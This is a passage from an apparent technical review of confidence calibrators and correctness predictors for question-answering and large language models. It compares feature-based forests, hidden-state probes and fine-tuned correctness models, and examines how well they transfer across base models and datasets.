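| Question filter of Garg and Moschitti | Question | 873 to 1,000,000 questions with scores | The system's score during training |
| Language model of Kapoor and colleagues | Text, through adjusted features | About 1,000 graded answers | Weights of the language model doing the judging |

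A random forest is the safer choice when labels are scarce and the base model provides probabilities. It trains in minutes at most, and a developer can check how each feature relates to correctness in several domains. But it can't use any information that the features leave out, and somebody has to choose new features for each task. For example, the length features that helped with SQuAD and web passages would be of little use for short questions without passages.

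A text-reading calibrator makes more sense when the answer contains evidence of an error, or when a commercial model provides no probabilities. It needs either many labels or a pretrained model that is good at the task. It also takes more computation to run. A BERT-sized calibrator roughly doubles the computation for a BERT-sized base model, but adds little for a model with billions of parameters.

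A calibrator that reads the text has more opportunities to learn surface cues, but small classifiers can also learn them from features such as passage length. With seven features, a developer can check for this by removing one at a time. A transformer has to be tested on data where each suspected cue no longer correlates with correct answers.

None of these studies gives a forest and a fine-tuned language model the same labelled answers and the same information about the base model's confidence. Kapoor and colleagues come closest, but they compare small classifiers and fine-tuning using language model features, not the lengths and probabilities used in 2020. The 2025 studies of correctness models focus on what a language model should read and whose answers it should learn from. A fair comparison would also vary the number of labelled answers, because the forest should do better with a few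 hundred but could do worse with many thousands.

The developer can combine the two by giving a small classifier the transformer's score as a feature alongside MaxProb. The classifier then learns from held-out questions how much weight to give the score. Zhang and colleagues added embeddings to the 2020 features in a similar way. If the transformer is as weak as the 2022 text calibrator, the classifier could learn to ignore the score, at least on data like the classifier's training set.

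## Transfer of correctness predictors for large language models

The base models in the 2020 experiments chose a span from a passage, so a calibrator could compare the probabilities of a fixed list of candidates. A large language model writes its answer one token at a time and can express the same answer in many ways. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" split the probability that a span model would give to one string, so one wording can have a low probability even when the answer as a whole has a high one. Companies that sell access to language models also often withhold the probabilities and internal states.

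Free text is also harder to mark, because exact match would reject almost every full sentence. Some researchers count an answer as right if its ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with the reference, exceeds 0.3. In its common form, this rule would accept "10 March 1878" when the reference is "10 March 1876", because two of the three words match. It would reject a 20-word sentence that correctly names France if the reference is just "France". Other researchers have a second language model compare each answer with the reference. Either way, the predictor learns patterns in the marking as well as in the base model's answers.

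Trained predictors for these models use three kinds of input: features of the model's answers to repeated or altered queries, a language model's hidden states, and the text of the question and answer.

### Repeated and altered queries

Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, built a calibrator that needs only the text a model returns. They ask the same question several times with different sampling methods, then again after altering the input. To alter the input, they translate it into French and back, reorder sentences that contain names, repeat one of those sentences, or delete common words such as "the". In their example, a SQuAD passage about the Normans mentions France, Denmark, Iceland and Norway, and the model's answer to which country Normandy is in changes from one version of the passage to another.

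Each kind of query supplies two features. The first is the number of different meanings among the answers, where two answers have the same meaning if each implies the other. The second is the average word overlap between answers. For answers of at least two sentences, another feature measures whether one part contradicts the rest. A logistic regression learns the weights of these features from 1,000 labeled answers.

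The calibrator had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96 on the answers of four language models to four datasets. It beat the best untrained method in all 16 cases, by 0.02 to 0.14. It takes five answers for each kind of query, but using three lowered the AUROC by at most 0.03.

The calibrator also works for base models it was not trained on. Pedapati and colleagues trained it on one model's answers and applied it to another's, always on the same dataset. Across the 48 combinations, the AUROC averaged about 0.02 lower than with a calibrator trained on the tested model, and was at most 0.08 lower. Unstable answers apparently indicate errors in a similar way in all four models.

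Transfer between datasets is likely to be harder, as Pedapati and colleagues acknowledge. On SQuAD, the most important feature for every base model was the overlap between answers given after the passage's sentences were reordered. On TriviaQA, which they used without passages, it was the overlap between repeated answers to the unaltered question. A one-sentence question has nothing to reorder, so a calibrator trained on SQuAD would rely on a feature that means something different on TriviaQA. Their transfer tests change the base model but not the dataset, so they don't measure the effect of this difference.

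### Hidden states

A probe's performance on free text depends partly on which token it reads. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), a probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has an AUROC on TriviaQA of 0.77 when it reads the end of the question and 0.83 when it reads the last token of the exact answer. On maths questions, the same change raises the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.95.

In *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained a random forest on hidden states and token probabilities and entropies. They tested it on TriviaQA, which depends on the model's memory, and CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage. The table compares the AUROC of forests trained and tested on the same dataset with that of forests trained on one and tested on the other. The "untrained" column gives the best of several scores based on token probabilities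 and entropies.

| Base model | Test dataset | Untrained | Trained on the other dataset | Trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | TriviaQA | 0.862 | 0.861 | 0.882 |
| Gemma 7B | CoQA | 0.725 | 0.730 | 0.762 |
| Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.853 | 0.863 | 0.874 |
| Llama 3 8B | CoQA | 0.716 | 0.725 | 0.769 |
| Llama 2 7B | TriviaQA | 0.773 | 0.881 | 0.897 |
| Llama 2 7B | CoQA | 0.603 | 0.764 | 0.807 |

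Changing the dataset lowers the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.04, and Liu and colleagues describe the method as robust. But for Gemma and Llama 3, that loss removes most of the benefit of training. After transfer, the forest's AUROC is at most 0.01 higher than that of the best untrained score. This comparison slightly understates the forest's practical advantage, because a developer wouldn't know in advance which untrained score would be best.

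Llama 2 is the exception, with leads of 0.11 and 0.16 after transfer. Its answers seem unusual, since one untrained score has an AUROC of 0.565 for Llama 2 on TriviaQA but about 0.85 for the other two models. The forest may have learned a quirk in how Llama 2 writes its answers or in how ROUGE scores them.

A forest without hidden states lost less in the same transfers, an average of 0.017 compared with 0.028 for the full forest. Hidden states contain more information about correctness, but more of it is specific to the training dataset. Losses were smaller in transfers between groups of subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, where the full forest lost an average of 0.012.

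A simpler probe transferred better in *No Answer Needed*, which uses the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model answers. Let $\mu_{\text{right}}$ be the average hidden state for questions that the model goes on to answer correctly, $\mu_{\text{wrong}}$ the average for the others, and $\mu$ the midpoint between them. The score of a new hidden state $h$ is its position along the line joining the two averages:

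$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu) \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}, \qquad w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}$$

The table compares the predictor's AUROC with that of a logistic regression whose input is an embedding of the question from a separate OpenAI model. Both were trained on TriviaQA, and the AUROCs are averaged over six base models.

| Test dataset | Question embedding | Hidden-state probe |
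|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The embedding is slightly better on TriviaQA but worse on every new dataset except GSM8K, where both are close to chance. On arithmetic the embedding does worse than chance, so the cues it learned from trivia questions are misleading there. Each row covers a single dataset, so the probe can't improve its score by recognising the dataset. The probe also needs few labels, since it performed as well with 2,560 questions as with all 48,540.

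Probes trained on narrower datasets, such as cities or birth years, sometimes transferred well and sometimes didn't. For most pairs of narrow datasets, the directions $w$ were close to orthogonal, which means that a hidden state's position along one gives little information about its position along the other. The direction from TriviaQA, which covers many topics, transferred best overall. This suggests that variety in the training questions helps, although TriviaQA was also the largest dataset.

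*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) tested several detectors that use a model's internal states and found that none did better than chance outside its training distribution. These detectors had to recognise hallucinations in general, which is a broader target than wrong answers to factual questions. The paper recommends narrower targets for future work.

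### Training on the answers of eight models

A correctness model reads the question and answer as text, so it can judge any base model's answers without access to that model's internals. Kapoor and colleagues trained each correctness model on the answers of a single base model. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues trained one on the answers of eight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

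They had each base model answer MMLU questions freely, in responses averaging 198 tokens, and used a judge model to mark the responses against the correct answers. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with low-rank adaptation to predict whether a response is correct. They prompted it with the base model's name, the question and the response, and took the probability of "yes" as its confidence. A specific correctness model is trained on about 10,000 responses from one base model, and the general correctness model is trained on the responses of all eight. The table shows their results on held-out questions, averaged over the eight base models. Accuracy is the percentage of responses that the correctness model classifies correctly as right or wrong.

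| Dataset | Correctness model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Specific | 80.7% | 2.6% | 0.825 |
| MMLU | General | 82.9% | 2.4% | 0.866 |
| TriviaQA | Specific | 84.4% | 2.4% | 0.869 |
| TriviaQA | General | 86.5% | 2.3% | 0.901 |

On MMLU, the general model gains 2.22 percentage points in accuracy and 0.041 in AUROC, with improvements for every base model. Xiao and colleagues trained a separate general model on TriviaQA answers and found similar gains.

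Some of the gain comes from longer training. The general model trains on eight times as many responses as each specific model, so it also takes eight times as many training steps. When Xiao and colleagues trained both kinds until they stopped improving, the AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B's answers rose from 0.857 to 0.894 for the specific model and from 0.890 to 0.912 for the general one, narrowing the gap from 0.033 to 0.018. With the extra training, the specific model's AUROC was slightly higher than the one the general model had in the main comparison.

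The remaining gain seems to come mostly from patterns the base models share, because removing their names from the prompt made little difference. In a version given only the chosen option instead of the full response, removing the names lowered the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847, still well above the specific model's 0.810.

The general model also works on base models absent from its training data. On Phi-3-mini's answers, it had an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a specific model trained on those answers. On Qwen3-32B's answers, the two were nearly equal, at 0.877 and 0.876. Hidden-state probes can also transfer between models. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that probes trained on one model's text detected invented entities in other models' text, with strong transfer among five models.

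### Predicting one's own errors

If a model had private information about its own errors, it should predict its own correctness better than other models can. Xiao and colleagues tested this on MMLU by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B to each predict its own correctness and the other's. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Predictor and input | Qwen's answers | Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, question only | 0.763 | 0.753 |
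| Llama, question only | 0.732 | 0.747 |
| Qwen, question and response | 0.838 | 0.875 |
| Llama, question and response | 0.784 | 0.788 |

When the predictors have access to the response, Qwen predicts whether Llama's answers are correct much better than Llama does, probably because Qwen answers more questions correctly itself. It scores 83.5% on MMLU, compared with 78.3% for Llama.

When the predictors don't see the response, knowing the right answer helps them less, so this is a fairer test of self-knowledge. Xiao and colleagues emphasise that Qwen and Llama classify Llama's answers about equally well, with accuracies of 78.2% and 77.6%. These accuracies are weak evidence, because always predicting "right" would be correct for about 78.3% of the questions. The AUROCs are more informative, and they don't rule out a small advantage for self-prediction. In the three model pairs with published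 AUROCs for this setting, self-prediction scores higher than cross-prediction by an average of 0.005 to 0.013. In the two pairs where the predictors read the response, it scores lower by about 0.015.

In tests without fine-tuning, Gemma 3 4B predicted the correctness of its own answers with an AUROC of 0.587, while Qwen3-8B reached 0.822 on the same answers. Using a stronger model as the judge therefore helps much more than any private information a model may have about its own errors.

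This is compatible with *No Answer Needed*, where the base model's own hidden states transferred better than the embedding from a separate embedding model, because that test did not include the hidden states of a second language model. Liu and colleagues passed Llama 2 7B's questions and answers through Gemma 7B and trained the forest on Gemma's hidden states. On TriviaQA, this raised the AUROC from 0.897 to 0.925. When they did the same for Llama 3 8B, the AUROC fell from 0.874 to 0.843. The hidden states therefore don't have to come from the model that wrote the answer, though another model's can work better or worse.

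### Coverage at 5% risk

Xiao and colleagues also used the general model to decide when to abstain. They report that, at a risk of 5%, a system could show 30.0% more of Llama 3 70B's answers with the general model than with Llama's own confidence, and 10.8% more than with a specific correctness model.

These figures are almost certainly percentage points of coverage. Llama's own confidence has an AUROC of 0.584, barely better than chance, compared with 0.849 for the general model. Because Llama's confidence ranks answers so poorly, its coverage at 5% risk should be far below the general model's, and a relative difference of 30% would be surprisingly small.

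Llama's own confidence is also a very weak baseline, so the 10.8-point gain over the specific model better measures what training on several base models adds. The specific model trained for only one pass through its data, and longer training would probably narrow the gap. A perfect ranking would allow about 82% coverage at this risk, given Llama's accuracy of 78.3%.

### From MMLU to TriviaQA

The correctness models in that test were trained on MMLU answers and ranked answers to other MMLU questions. To test transfer to a different dataset, Xiao and colleagues applied the general model trained on MMLU to answers from TriviaQA. The figures appear to be for Llama 3.1 8B's answers. P(True) is the probability of "yes" without fine-tuning.

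| Confidence score | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 82.7% | 15.5% | 0.839 |
| Specific model trained on TriviaQA | 84.4% | 2.3% | 0.895 |
| General model trained on MMLU | 82.8% | 10.5% | 0.896 |
| The same, recalibrated on TriviaQA | 84.4% | 3.1% | 0.896 |

The general model is poorly calibrated on the new dataset, with a calibration error of 10.5%. Recalibrating it on 5% of the TriviaQA data, or about 700 marked answers, makes it as accurate as the specific model and brings its calibration error within one percentage point of that model's. Xiao and colleagues conclude that correctness prediction transfers better between model families than between datasets.

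The general model's ranking transfers to TriviaQA better than its probabilities do. Even before recalibration, it ranks TriviaQA answers as well as the specific model trained on them. A general model trained on TriviaQA reaches 0.905 for the same base model, so training on a different dataset lowers the score by about 0.009. Abstention depends on ranking, so the model transfers much better for this purpose than its calibration error suggests. However, this result comes from one base model and one pair of datasets, both of which mainly test factual knowledge.

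Recalibration can repair probabilities without improving the ranking because, like Platt scaling, it passes every score through the same curve. If the curve always rises, the order of the answers doesn't change, and neither does the AUROC. Suppose answers scored 0.55 on a new dataset are right 40% of the time and answers scored 0.75 are right 65% of the time. Recalibration changes the scores to 0.40 and 0.65. This reduces the calibration error and makes the predictor more accurate, because it now classifies the first group as wrong. But a wrong answer from the second group still ranks above a right answer from the first. Xiao and colleagues used a flexible curve that doesn't have to rise everywhere, but the unchanged AUROC indicates that the order stayed essentially the same.

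Recalibration helps with abstention by giving a better threshold. An operator who wants to show only answers with at least a 90% chance of being right can't trust a score of 0.9 on a new dataset without using some marked answers from that dataset to check how often answers with that score are correct. Recalibration therefore isn't possible in advance for a dataset that appears only after deployment.

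Training settings also affect calibration. When Xiao and colleagues updated a specific model's weights after every example, it classified 81.0% of answers correctly but had a calibration error of 14.6%. Updating after every 16 examples lowered accuracy to 79.2% and calibration error to 2.5%, and they chose this setting for its low calibration error. Developers who only need to rank answers might do better with smaller batches, but these results don't include AUROCs.

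### Several training datasets and one unseen dataset

In 2020, adding a known out-of-domain dataset to the calibrator's training data raised coverage on a mixture of familiar questions and questions from a different, unknown dataset. The closest equivalent for language models is *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, which trained predictors on 41 datasets and tested them on eight others. The test datasets covered types of task missing from the training data, including summarisation and answering questions from memory. Each example pairs an input with a correct or incorrect answer, and random guessing is right half the time.

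The table gives the average accuracy on the eight unseen datasets. The first column is for predictors trained only on TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions. The base model is Llama 2 7B Chat.

| Predictor | Trained on TruthfulQA | Trained on 41 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on hidden states | 54.4% | 69.2% |
| Difference between average hidden states | 50.7% | 70.5% |
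| Fine-tuned language model | 56.5% | 77.7% |

The additional datasets raise accuracy by about 15 to 21 points. Without them, training gives worse results than simply prompting the model to judge the answers, which was right about 63% of the time. The logistic regression trained on TruthfulQA was 82.3% accurate on TruthfulQA itself, so what it learned barely applied to other datasets.

The probes gained more from the variety of training datasets than from the amount of data. Training on ten examples from each dataset, about 410 in total, worked about as well as training on 800 from each. Accuracy also generally rose with the number of training tasks. The fine-tuned model did worse than the probes when trained on one task, but much better when trained on all 14. This may be because fine-tuning gives a predictor more freedom to learn the peculiarities of a single dataset, which stop being useful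 once the training data contains many datasets.

Even training on 41 datasets doesn't fully replace training on data from the test dataset. Adding the test datasets' own training examples raised the logistic regression's average accuracy to 79.1%. Much of that increase came from the two summarisation datasets. On one of them, XSum, accuracy rose from 64.0% to 90.2%, and the fine-tuned model reached 96.2%. GPT-4 wrote many of the false answers in these datasets, so the high scores may mean that the false summaries have recognisable features.

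These predictors therefore judged supplied answers rather than the base model's own. A base model's natural errors may be harder to detect than false answers written by another model. Another limitation is the use of accuracy, which depends on a fixed score cut-off for counting an answer as true. A shift in the scores can lower a probe's accuracy without harming its ranking of answers, as happened when Xiao and colleagues moved from MMLU to TriviaQA. Recalibration might partly fix the low accuracy of the probes trained on TruthfulQA.

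Other studies combine datasets but test on the ones they trained on. When Xiao and colleagues trained a general model on MMLU and TriviaQA together, its AUROC rose on both datasets, by 0.005 to 0.011 across two base models. *Teaching with Lies* (2025) fine-tuned a detector on HaluEval, a set of hallucinated answers. Its F1 score was 0.793 on HaluEval but 0.675 on the medical dataset MedHallu. Training on both datasets gave good results on both, but this doesn't show how well the detector would do on a third.

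*Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) trains detectors to find wrong steps in a model's reasoning, using all the datasets but one, and tests them on the dataset left out. The larger detector's AUROC ranged from 0.592 to 0.913, depending heavily on which dataset was left out. A smaller detector was consistently worse on three of the datasets, by up to 0.399. The transfer test doesn't include detectors trained on a single dataset, so it can't show how much the variety of training data contributed.
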